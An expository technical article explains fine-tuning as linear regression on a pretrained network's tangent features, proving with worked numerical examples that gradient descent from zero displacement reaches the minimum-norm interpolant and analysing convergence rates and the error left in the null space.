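# Fine-tuning as linear regression on pretrained features: gradient descent from zero and the minimum-norm interpolant

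## What does it mean to treat fine-tuning as linear regression?

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned a more general task. A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as a sentence or an image, and returns one or more numbers. Its output also depends on θ, a long list of adjustable parameters called weights. The strongest networks have trillions of weights, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first stage of training, pretraining, finds weights θ₀ that do well on a task with plentiful data, such as filling in missing words in text. Fine-tuning then starts from θ₀ and trains on a smaller set of labelled examples of a target task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. Both stages usually use some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction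 that lowers the error fastest. As Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021), fine-tuning on a task differs from ordinary training on it only in where the weights start.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ask why a model with 10⁸ or more weights can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting, which means memorising those examples and failing on others. One way to study this is to replace the network near its pretrained weights θ₀ with a model simple enough to solve on paper. Linear regression is the obvious candidate. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and picks the weights that minimise the squared error, the sum over training examples of (label − prediction)². Because the features are fixed, the error is a quadratic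 function of the weights, so it has no bad local minima and linear algebra gives its minimisers in closed form.

### The expansion around the pretrained weights

Write w = θ − θ₀ for the displacement, the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones. For small w, calculus supplies the first-order Taylor expansion

f(x; θ₀ + w) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·w, where φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀).

The first term on the right is the output of the pretrained network, which stays fixed during fine-tuning. The vector φ(x) holds the tangent features of x, one per weight. Each is the rate at which the output would change if only that weight changed. The inner product φ(x)·w multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The linearised model takes the right-hand side as its exact output. It ignores the network's curvature, and the resulting error grows at most with the square of the length of w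 when the gradients change smoothly.

The linearised model is linear only in w. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) stresses that it remains highly non-linear in the input, because φ(x) is computed using every layer of the pretrained network. For example, a linearised image classifier adds up sensitivities that the full network computed from the pixels, rather than the pixel values themselves.

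Results about this model usually assume "zero initialisation", which means that the displacement w starts at zero, not the weights. The weights start at θ₀, which can be arbitrarily large. Likewise, a "small" solution is one with a small displacement, which keeps the model near its pretrained state but does not tend to shrink the weights themselves. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training objective. They note that ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is the special case θ₀ = 0.

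The target of the regression shifts too. The pretrained output is already in the prediction, so φ(x)·w only has to supply the difference, the target residual

r = y − f(x; θ₀).

If the label is 12 and the pretrained network outputs 2, the displacement must contribute 10. If the pretrained network already gets an example exactly right, r = 0 and no change is needed. Regressing on y itself would count the pretrained output twice, so the closed-form solution in *LQF* contains the labels minus the pretrained outputs. In the same paper, Achille and colleagues handle classification by coding each class as a vector with a single non-zero entry and fitting those vectors by squared error. A network with several outputs has one feature vector for each output. This lengthens the algebra but changes little else, so the rest of this discussion assumes a single output.

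### Tuning the last layer and tuning everything

Most networks end in a linear step. The earlier layers, with weights u, turn the input into a vector of activations h(x; u), and the output layer, with weights v, takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = v·h(x; u).

The last-layer features are the activations computed with the pretrained u₀. If we freeze u₀ and train only v, the output is exactly linear in v, however far v moves. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, observe that the network and its linearisation are then identical. People trained only the last layer long before anyone talked about tangent features. Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, note that this approach needs little compute or data and avoids local optima, but that the frozen features may be too inflexible to fit a complicated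 new task well.

If instead all the weights move, the linear model is only approximate, and its features are the tangent features. The two sets are closely related. Differentiating v·h(x; u) with respect to v gives h(x; u₀), the last-layer features again. Differentiating with respect to u gives a second group of numbers, the sensitivities of the activations to the inner weights, each weighted by v₀. Hence

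φ(x) = [ h(x; u₀) , J(x)ᵀv₀ ],

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to u. The last-layer features are one block of the tangent features, and tuning the last layer alone amounts to forcing the rest of w to stay at zero.

A network with one hidden layer gives a concrete example of the two blocks. With N hidden units and d input coordinates, it computes f(x) = Σ vᵢσ(uᵢ·x), where σ is a fixed non-linear function. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the features in each block: the output weights contribute N features of the form σ(uᵢ·x), and the inner weights contribute Nd features built from σ′(uᵢ·x)x. With 1,000 hidden units and 500 input coordinates, there are 1,000 last-layer features and 500,000 inner-layer features. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Fang, Dong and Zhang, 2020)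 derives the same split for random inner weights. In that case, the last-layer block alone is an older method known as random features, and the tangent model adds the inner block.

The inner block contains v₀, so the tangent features of a pretrained network depend on the output layer attached to it. A new task often needs a new output layer, and if that layer starts at exactly zero, J(x)ᵀv₀ is zero and the tangent features reduce to the last-layer features. (The pretrained output is then also zero, so r = y.) Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, first train a linear classifier on the frozen activations and then take gradients through it. Malladi and colleagues do the same in their standard set-up. In their other set-up, they append a prompt such as "This is [MASK]." to the input and reuse the pretrained weights that score words like "great"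 and "terrible", so they need no new layer.

Mu and colleagues also parameterise the output layer differently. Since v₀·h + (v − v₀)·h = v·h, they combine the pretrained output with the output-layer term and train v itself. Their model is the same function of the input as the linearised model, but v starts at v₀, whereas the displacement v − v₀ starts at zero.

One comparison in *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) shows how much the inner block can add. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, regression on the last-layer features of a pretrained image network misclassified 33.9% of test images. Regression on the network's tangent features misclassified 19.0%, and full fine-tuning misclassified 15.9%. In this case at least, a linear model with more features could achieve much of fine-tuning's gain over a new output layer.

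### The feature matrix and the kernel matrix

For n training examples and p trainable weights, the feature matrix Φ is the n × p matrix whose rows are the feature vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ). The product Φw contains the changes that a displacement w makes to the n training outputs. If r also denotes the vector of target residuals, fine-tuning in the linear model means minimising ‖r − Φw‖² over w. The algebra is the same for tangent features and last-layer features, except that Φ has a different number of columns.

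The kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ is n × n, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). A gradient step on example j moves the weights along φ(xⱼ), which changes the output on example i in proportion to that entry. If the entry is zero, the step leaves the output on example i unchanged. The tangent features come in blocks, one for each layer, so K is a sum with one term per layer, as Lee and colleagues write it. One of these terms comes from the last-layer features.

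K is often far smaller than Φ. For 24 examples and 10⁸ weights, Φ has 2.4 billion entries and K has 576. Maddox and colleagues therefore solve an n × n system instead of a p × p one. Training the linear model also doesn't require storing Φ, because φ(x)·w can be computed directly with a modified pass through the network, as Mu and colleagues do.

### From random networks to pretrained ones

With tangent features, K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. The name comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which studied gradient descent on fully connected networks with independent Gaussian initial weights, not fine-tuning. In any network, the current tangent kernel determines how the outputs change at each moment of training, but this is hard to use because the kernel changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely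 wide, the kernel converges to a non-random formula that depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant during training. Under squared error, the outputs then obey a linear differential equation. A year later, Lee and colleagues restated the result in terms of weights, showing that a wide enough network trains like its first-order Taylor expansion around its starting point.

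The kernel can be computed from gradients at any θ₀, whether random or pretrained. Using a trained model's gradients as features predates the 2018 theorem, and Maddox and colleagues trace the practice to the Fisher kernel of 1998. The theorem added a reason to regard those features as a description of training. Mu and colleagues applied the expansion to the upper layers of pretrained image networks, arguing that pretrained weights already lie close to a good solution for the new task. Maddox and colleagues linearised whole trained networks, and Malladi and colleagues applied the approach to language models. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists later uses in continual learning, privacy-preserving updates and task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts the weight changes learned on different tasks.

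In a random wide network, averaging over many independent weights gives a formula for the kernel. With a pretrained θ₀ there is no such formula, so we have to compute the kernel from the network's gradients, which reflect whatever pretraining did to the weights. The resulting features ought to suit real tasks better than random ones, but the original proof no longer applies. Malladi and colleagues extended the infinite-width argument to pretrained networks under assumptions about how well the new task matches the old. For pretrained language models in practice, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) still describes the support for the linear approximation as empirical, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks the approximation on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, before relying on it. Whether a given network stays close to its linear approximation is a separate question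 from what the linear model implies, which is easier to work out.

### Why the data leave the answer open

Suppose a toy network has two weights and one training example, with features (3, 4) and target residual 10. A displacement (w₁, w₂) fits the example if 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10. The solutions form a line in the plane, so there are infinitely many, including (2, 1), (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.6). Each is an interpolant, meaning a displacement that fits every training label exactly.

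The geometry is the same in any number of dimensions. The row space of Φ consists of all linear combinations of the training examples' feature vectors. In the toy case, it is the line through the origin and (3, 4). The null space consists of the directions orthogonal to all of those feature vectors. Moving the weights in any of these directions doesn't change the linear model's output on any training example. In the toy case, the null space is the line through the origin and (4, −3), because 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0.

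Orthogonal projection splits any displacement into a part in each space. Imagine light falling at right angles onto the sheet: the shadow of w is its row-space part, and what remains, pointing straight off the sheet, is its null-space part. When the rows of Φ are linearly independent, K has an inverse and the projections are

P_row = ΦᵀK⁻¹Φ and P_null = I − P_row,

where I is the identity matrix. They split (2, 1) into (1.2, 1.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Only the first piece affects the training example.

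The pseudo-inverse Φ⁺ maps residuals back to displacements. Φ has no ordinary inverse because it sends many displacements to the same outputs. Of these displacements, the pseudo-inverse returns the one in the row space. For independent rows, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives a formula that becomes Φ⁺ = ΦᵀK⁻¹ in the present notation. In the toy case, K is the single number 25, Φ⁺ is (3, 4)/25, and Φ⁺r is (1.2, 1.6). For dependent rows, the pseudo-inverse is defined using the singular value decomposition, which describes Φ as a set of stretches along perpendicular directions. The pseudo-inverse undoes every non-zero stretch and returns a displacement with no component in the directions that Φ sends to zero.

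A model is overparametrised when it has more weights, p, than training constraints, n. The null space of its feature matrix then has at least p − n dimensions, and adding any null-space vector to one interpolant gives another. With 10⁸ weights and 24 examples, the weights can move in at least 99,999,976 independent directions without changing the fit. Having more weights than constraints does not guarantee that an interpolant exists. There is none if two examples have identical features but different residuals, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the case of a network whose output depends on fewer than n of its weights. An interpolant does exist if the rows of the feature matrix are linearly independent. Shachaf and colleagues note that when the features are the raw inputs, as in their linear setting, data from a continuous distribution give independent rows with high probability.

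The interpolants all fit the training set exactly, so they have the same training error, but their outputs can differ on new inputs. For a new input with features (4, −3), the displacement (1.2, 1.6) leaves the pretrained output unchanged, while (2, 1) raises it by 5. An arbitrary algorithm could stop at an interpolant that loses what pretraining achieved, so Shachaf and colleagues look to gradient descent to explain why fine-tuning succeeds. On the toy problem, gradient descent started from zero displacement with a small enough step converges to (1.2, 1.6), the point on the line closest to the origin.

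## Why does gradient descent from zero reach the minimum-norm solution?

The updates in gradient descent must be what keeps the displacement short, because the squared error does not penalize length. Each step changes the weights only along the feature vectors of the training examples. Only one interpolant is a combination of those vectors, and it is also the shortest interpolant.

### The proof

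Take the loss

L(w) = ½‖Φw − r‖²,

where the ½ only tidies the gradient. Assume for now that K is invertible. Write e = r − Φw for the training residual, the part of the target residual that w has not yet fitted. The gradient of the loss is −Φᵀe, so a step of size η takes the displacement w_t to

w_{t+1} = w_t + ηΦᵀe_t.

The vector Φᵀe_t is the sum of the training examples' feature vectors, each multiplied by that example's residual. An example whose output is still too low adds some of its feature vector to the displacement, and an example that already fits adds nothing. The starting point, zero, lies in the row space, and every step adds another vector from it, so after any number of steps w_t = Φᵀa_t for some list a_t of n coefficients. This holds for any step size, even one that makes training diverge.

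The row space contains exactly one interpolant. If Φᵀa fits the data, then ΦΦᵀa = r, or Ka = r, and the only solution is a = K⁻¹r. If the training error goes to zero, the displacement therefore has to approach

w* = ΦᵀK⁻¹r.

To see that w* is the shortest interpolant, take any other interpolant w and let v = w − w*. Both fit the data, so Φv = r − r = 0 and v lies in the null space. Since w* lies in the row space, the two are orthogonal, and Pythagoras gives

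‖w‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖².

Any other interpolant is longer than w* by exactly this null-space part.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use the same argument for training on one example at a time. They point out that the equation Ka = r involves the data only through inner products, so solving n linear equations gives the solution that training would reach. They did this for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the raw pixels as features. The kernel matrix took 30 gigabytes, a 24-core workstation solved the system in under three minutes, and the resulting model misclassified 1.2% of the test digits.

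### The path and the step size

The proof assumes that the training error reaches zero, which depends on the step size. Multiplying the update by Φ and subtracting from r gives a rule for the residual alone:

e_{t+1} = (I − ηK)e_t, so e_t = (I − ηK)ᵗr.

The displacement is the sum of all the steps so far,

w_t = ηΦᵀ[I + (I − ηK) + … + (I − ηK)ᵗ⁻¹]r.

The bracket is a geometric series. For ordinary numbers, 1 + q + … + qᵗ⁻¹ = (1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q), and with q = 1 − ηλ the denominator is ηλ. The matrix version works the same way and gives the closed form

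w_t = ΦᵀK⁻¹[I − (I − ηK)ᵗ]r.

Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, derive this formula by induction. If (I − ηK)ᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows, the bracket tends to I and w_t tends to w*.

Whether it shrinks depends on the eigenvalues of K, which are all positive when K is invertible. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ. That factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 when 0 < η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, so gradient descent converges for every target residual exactly when

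0 < η < 2/λ_max.

At η = 2/λ_max, the residual along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step and never shrinks. At larger η, it grows. Small eigenvalues don't prevent convergence, but they make it slow, as the next section explains.

The bound depends on how one scales the loss. Nonnenmacher and colleagues average the error over the n training examples, which divides the gradient by n, so their condition is η < 2n/λ_max. One can also choose a safe step size without computing eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of K add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the feature vectors. Since λ_max cannot exceed that sum, any positive η below 2/(‖φ(x₁)‖² + … + ‖φ(xₙ)‖²) works for the unaveraged loss.

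Gradient descent run to convergence gives the same solution as ridge regression with a vanishingly weak penalty. Ridge regression adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Its solution is Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r, which also tends to w* as λ goes to zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari study the ridge path instead of the gradient path because both connect the starting point to the same interpolant.

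### An example with three weights

Suppose the linear model has three weights and two training examples. The feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and r = (3, 0): the pretrained output is 3 too low on the first example and already correct on the second. Each feature vector has squared length 2 and their inner product is 1, so

K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and K⁻¹ = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]],

with each inner bracket listing one row. Then K⁻¹r = (2, −1), and

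w* = 2·(1, 0, 1) − 1·(0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 1).

This changes the first output by 2 + 1 = 3 and the second by −1 + 1 = 0, as required. The second example needed no correction, but it has a coefficient of −1 because adding the first feature vector twice raises the second output by 2, and subtracting the second feature vector once cancels that increase.

The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), so every interpolant has the form (2 + c, −1 + c, 1 − c), with squared length 6 + 3c². Setting c = 1 gives (3, 0, 0), which many people would call the simplest solution because it changes only one weight, but its squared length is 9, against 6 for (2, −1, 1). A short Euclidean length tends to mean many small changes, so gradient descent need not reach the solution that changes the fewest weights.

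The eigenvalues of K are 3 and 1, so step sizes below 2/3 converge. With η = ½, the first four steps are:

| Steps taken | Displacement | Training residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | (0, −1.5) |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0) |
| 3 | (1.875, −0.75, 1.125) | (0, −0.375) |
| 4 | (1.875, −0.9375, 0.9375) | (0.1875, 0) |

In every row, the first two coordinates of the displacement add up to the third, so the displacement is orthogonal to (1, 1, −1) and stays in the row space. It is exactly three quarters of (2, −1, 1) after two steps and fifteen sixteenths after four. With η = 1, the residual goes from (3, 0) to (−3, −3), (6, 6) and (−12, −12), so the displacement diverges, though it remains in the row space.

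### The smallest function that fits

The result can also be stated in terms of functions instead of weights. The linear model can add corrections of the form g(x) = φ(x)·w to the pretrained output. Different displacements w may produce the same function, so the norm of g is defined as the length of the shortest one. With this norm, the functions form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Nonnenmacher and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolant gives the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data.

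The definition makes this easy to check. If a function fits the data, the shortest displacement behind it is an interpolant, and no interpolant is shorter than w*. Hence no fitting function has a smaller norm than the one w* produces. That function is

g*(x) = a₁φ(x₁)·φ(x) + … + aₙφ(xₙ)·φ(x), with a = K⁻¹r,

and its squared norm is rᵀK⁻¹r, which is 6 in the example. A new input with features (0, 0, 1) has inner product 1 with both training examples, so its correction is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. The product of (2, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) gives the same number.

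The formula shows which corrections have a small norm. In the example, raising both training outputs by 1 requires a displacement with squared norm 2/3, while raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 requires one with squared norm 2, three times as large. Moving the outputs in opposite directions requires a larger displacement because the two feature vectors have a positive inner product.

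Since only inner products appear, two networks with different features but the same kernel end up with the same correction. The function version also makes sense when there are infinitely many weights, so it is common in the theory of wide networks. In *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Satpathi and Srikant (2021) study randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer. They prove that gradient descent on the full non-linear network ends close to the interpolant that the linearised model would have reached. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/8) as the width m grows.

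### Starting from somewhere else

Gradient descent can start from a non-zero displacement w₀, for example when someone trains the linearised model on one dataset and then continues training on another with the same features.

Every step still lies in the row space of the current data, so the null-space part of w₀ never changes. The row-space part converges to w* wherever it started. The limit is

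w_∞ = w* + P_null w₀.

Gradient descent from w₀ reaches the interpolant nearest to w₀. The displacement u = w − w₀ starts at zero and has to fit r − Φw₀, so by the earlier proof it ends at the shortest u that does so. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) state the result in this more general form in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Dodd and Harrison (2002), in *Steepest Descent for Generalised and Regularised Solution of Linear Operator Equations*, show that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly when the starting point lies in the row space.

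In the example, a start at (1, 0, 1) lies in the row space and leads to (2, −1, 1) as before. A start at (1, 1, −1) lies in the null space and leads to

(2, −1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) = (3, 0, 0).

A run that starts at (1, 1, −1) has the same training residuals as the run from zero in the table, because this displacement changes neither training output. Each of its displacements is the one in the table plus (1, 1, −1). On the new input with features (0, 0, 1), the final correction is therefore 0, whereas the run from zero gave 1. A start at (1, 0, 0) lies in neither space. Gradient descent leaves its component along (1, 1, −1), which is one third of that vector, unchanged and converges to (7/3, −2/3, 2/3).

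Mu and colleagues train the output weights v instead of the displacement v − v₀. By the same rule, this choice doesn't change the learned function, because both runs end at the interpolant nearest to v₀. Resetting v to zero before training would generally produce a different function, because it would remove the null-space part of v₀.

What survives from the start can be useful or harmful. Shachaf and colleagues consider a case where the pretraining task and the target task are both exactly linear in the input, with true weights θ_S and θ_T. Fine-tuning then ends at

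P_null θ_S + P_row θ_T.

The model adopts the target task's weights in the directions that the training data cover and keeps the pretrained weights everywhere else. Nonnenmacher and colleagues find a similar effect in wide, randomly initialised networks with the ReLU non-linearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output after training is the minimum-norm fit to the labels, plus a term that comes from the null-space part of the initial weights. Because this term is random and does not depend on the labels, it generally makes test performance worse. They suggest shrinking the initial weights to suppress it. In a pretrained model, the term contains whatever pretraining learned in the directions that the training data do not cover, so there is less reason to suppress it.

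### Minibatches and momentum

Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient at each step on a minibatch, a small subset of the training examples. This gradient is a combination of the minibatch's feature vectors, so the steps also stay in the row space. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that if the training error goes to zero, the limit does not depend on the minibatch size.

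The table also covers this case. In each row, one of the two residuals is zero, so each full step uses only one example. Alternating between the two examples one at a time, starting with the first, would therefore produce the same displacements.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested the prediction on wide networks trained on 100 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. They trained each network until the squared error fell below 10⁻⁵. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave practically the same test error as full gradient descent for a large range of minibatch sizes, whether or not they shuffled the data. The networks had random initial weights and were close to their linear approximations, so the experiment is more a test of the algebra than of fine-tuning in practice.

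Momentum adds a multiple of the previous move to each step. If all the earlier moves lie in the row space, so does that multiple. Gunasekar and colleagues state the result for runs that start at zero, using either Polyak's heavy-ball method or Nesterov's acceleration. The argument also works from a non-zero start if there is no momentum at the first step, and the limit is again the interpolant nearest to the start. Minibatches and momentum change the speed of training and the range of step sizes that converge, so the bound 2/λ_max applies only to plain gradient descent on the full training set.

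The gradient of any loss on the training outputs is a combination of feature vectors. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore extend the result to every loss whose minimum for each example lies at a single finite output, namely the label. An example is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The result does not carry over directly to cross-entropy on class labels, which has no finite minimum, or to the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and so generally moves the steps out of the row space. A later section covers both cases.

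### Repeated and contradictory examples

We have assumed so far that K is invertible. It is not when one training example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, for instance when the same input occurs twice. If the labels are consistent, interpolants still exist. The coefficients a are no longer unique, since we can move part of one copy's coefficient to the other, but every valid choice gives the same displacement Φᵀa.

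If labels for the same input disagree, there is no interpolant. Suppose two annotators label an input with features (1, 0, 1), and their labels leave target residuals of 3 and 1. A correction of 2 minimizes the squared error, and the shortest displacement that produces it is (1, 0, 1). Gradient descent from zero reaches this displacement. Neither label fits exactly, but the remaining residuals are +1 and −1, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

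The general rule follows from the same cancellation. The vector r is the sum of a part that some displacement can produce and a part orthogonal to everything displacements can produce. The matrix Φᵀ sends the second part to zero, so it never moves the weights. Gradient descent fits the first part and converges to Φ⁺r, the shortest displacement that minimises the squared error. The closed form still holds with the pseudo-inverse of K in place of K⁻¹, and the step-size condition is unchanged. Kammerer and Nashed (1971), in *Iterative Methods for Best Approximate Solutions of Linear Integral Equations*, prove this for equations in infinitely many dimensions as well and include the null-space term for a non-zero start.

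With a fixed step size, minibatch gradient descent no longer converges exactly here. If the steps alternate between the two annotators' labels and η = ½, the correction jumps between 3 and 1 forever, because each step fits one label perfectly. The step size has to shrink over time for the correction to settle at 2.

Near-contradictions are more troublesome than exact ones. If we change the second feature vector to (1, 0.1, 1) and keep the target residuals of 3 and 1, K becomes invertible and the minimum-norm interpolant is (1.5, −20, 1.5). The middle weight is large because it is multiplied by only 0.1 but has to account for the difference of 2 between the residuals. Even the minimum-norm interpolant can therefore have a very large norm, in which case the linear approximation may no longer hold.

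When there are more examples than weights, such as when someone tunes a 1,000-weight output layer on 50,000 examples, the null space usually contains only the zero vector. There is then only one least-squares solution, so the starting weights don't affect the limit. Nonnenmacher and colleagues show that in this underparametrised case the choice of optimiser doesn't affect the limit either, as long as training converges.

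### Who found it

Recent papers, including one by Shachaf and colleagues and two later ones, often credit the result to Gunasekar and colleagues. But Gunasekar and colleagues describe the minimum-norm limit as already known and use it as the starting point for studying other optimisers. Zhang and colleagues had published their version two years earlier, when discussing why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise.

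The mathematics predates fine-tuning by decades. Numerical analysts call the same update the Landweber iteration, after Landweber's 1951 dissertation, *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, which applied it to fluid flow around elongated bodies. Kammerer and Nashed attribute to Bialy (1959) a convergence theorem for the iteration x ← x + α(y − Ax), where A has no negative eigenvalues and α is below 2 divided by its largest eigenvalue. If Ax = y has a solution, the iteration converges to the minimum-norm solution plus the null-space component of the starting point. Setting A = ΦᵀΦ and y = Φᵀr gives the theorem about fine-tuning, including the step-size condition and the effect of a non-zero start.

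Kammerer and Nashed also discuss a method that Cimmino published in 1938. Each training equation φ(xᵢ)·w = rᵢ defines a flat surface in the space of weights. Cimmino's method reflects the current guess through each surface, puts a mass at each reflection, and moves to the centre of mass. If each mass equals the squared length of the corresponding feature vector, this is a gradient step with η = 2/(‖φ(x₁)‖² + … + ‖φ(xₙ)‖²). In the three-weight example, η = 2/4 = ½, so Cimmino's method would produce the same displacements as those in the table. The first reflections of zero are (3, 0, 3) and zero itself, and their midpoint is (1.5, 0, 1.5).

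## How do the residuals shrink, and what stays unlearned?

Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, but at different speeds for different parts of the solution. It may fit one part of the target residual in a single step and take thousands of steps to fit another. It never learns the part of the true displacement that lies in the null space.

### One rate for each eigenvector

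As the previous section showed, each step of gradient descent changes the training residual to

e_{t+1} = (I − ηK)e_t.

K is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and a gradient step rescales each pattern without mixing it with the others. Splitting r into these patterns gives

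e_t = (1 − ηλ₁)ᵗ(u₁·r)u₁ + … + (1 − ηλₙ)ᵗ(uₙ·r)uₙ.

In the three-weight example, the feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and r = (3, 0). The eigenvalue 3 belongs to the pattern (1, 1), in which both outputs are wrong by the same amount. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to (1, −1), in which they are wrong in opposite directions. The target residual contains equal amounts of both:

(3, 0) = 1.5·(1, 1) + 1.5·(1, −1).

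With η = ⅓, each step multiplies the first pattern by 1 − 3/3 = 0 and the second by 1 − 1/3 = ⅔. The first step removes the shared error completely and leaves (1, −1). Every later step multiplies what remains by ⅔, giving (0.67, −0.67), then (0.44, −0.44), and so on. The pretrained network had the second example exactly right, and the first step made it wrong by 1, so a run can temporarily increase the error on an example even though it ends with a perfect fit.

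The same formula explains why the residual in the previous section's table halved in length at every step. There η was ½, so the two factors were −½ and ½.

A pattern with a small eigenvalue takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps to shrink to 1% of its original size. Since η must stay below 2/λ_max, the slowest pattern takes at least about 2.3·λ_max/λ_min steps when that ratio is large. The near-contradiction from the previous section, with features (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.1, 1), has eigenvalues of about 4.005 and 0.005. With η = ¼, gradient descent takes about 3,700 steps to fit 99% of the slow pattern.

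Slow patterns also take long displacements to fit. Fitting the part of r along uᵢ takes a displacement of length |uᵢ·r|/√λᵢ, which is why the middle weight in the near-contradiction has to move to −20. If λᵢ is zero, no displacement can produce the pattern, and its factor is 1 at every step. This is why the residual kept its (1, −1) part forever when two annotators gave the same input different labels.

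Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured this ordering in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. They froze the model's weights and trained a single vector added to the activations in most layers. The training targets were the output probabilities of a copy of the model with a known vector added, so they could compare the trained vector with the known one. After 10,000 steps, training had recovered 99% of the known vector along the directions with the largest eigenvalues but 77% along those with the smallest. A prediction that held the matrix with these eigenvalues fixed throughout training had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the actual result, though it slightly overestimated the speed of learning in the slow directions. The experiment trained far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning, which probably made the linear prediction more accurate.

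### The error that remains in the weights

Suppose a true displacement w_true produces all the labels without noise, so that r = Φw_true. Let δ_t = w_true − w_t be the parameter error after t steps. The training residual is then e_t = Φδ_t, and the gradient step becomes

δ_{t+1} = (I − ηΦᵀΦ)δ_t.

This looks like the rule for the residual, but ΦᵀΦ has p rows and columns, where K has n. When K is invertible, n of the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are those of K, and the other p − n are zero. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space, and a step multiplies the error along them by 1 − 0 = 1. As the rest decays, the parameter error converges to

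δ_∞ = P_null w_true.

In the example, let the truth be (3, 0, 0), which fits both training labels but is not the minimum-norm solution. With η = ⅓, training proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | Displacement | Training residual | Parameter error | Squared length of parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 9 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (1.33, −0.33, 1) | (0.67, −0.67) | (1.67, 0.33, −1) | 3.89 |
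| Limit | (2, −1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | 3 |

The lasting error (1, 1, −1) lies in the null space, so neither training output depends on it. The original error (3, 0, 0) is the sum of (2, −1, 1), which training removes, and (1, 1, −1), which training leaves unchanged. As the training loss approaches zero, the squared parameter error therefore falls only to a third of its initial value.

### What the lasting error costs on new inputs

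Shachaf and colleagues express this as a formula for the test error in Theorem 4.1, which they present as a known result. As in the previous section, both tasks are linear in the input, with true weights θ_S and θ_T, and fine-tuning ends at P_null θ_S + P_row θ_T. The theorem assumes that pretraining learned θ_S exactly, which a linear model can do with at least as many source examples as input dimensions. It also assumes that the target inputs are linearly independent and that fine-tuning reaches zero training error.

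Subtracting the final weights from θ_T leaves the parameter error P_null(θ_T − θ_S), so the model's error on a new input x is x·P_null(θ_T − θ_S). To get the test error, Shachaf and colleagues square this and average over inputs. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ, which is the covariance matrix when the inputs average to zero. Then

test error = (θ_T − θ_S)ᵀ P_null Σ P_null (θ_T − θ_S).

The matrix Σ weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it, so a small lasting error in a direction where test inputs vary a lot can raise the test loss more than a large one in a direction where they barely vary. The same derivation works for the linearised model if tangent features replace the raw inputs and w_true replaces θ_T − θ_S.

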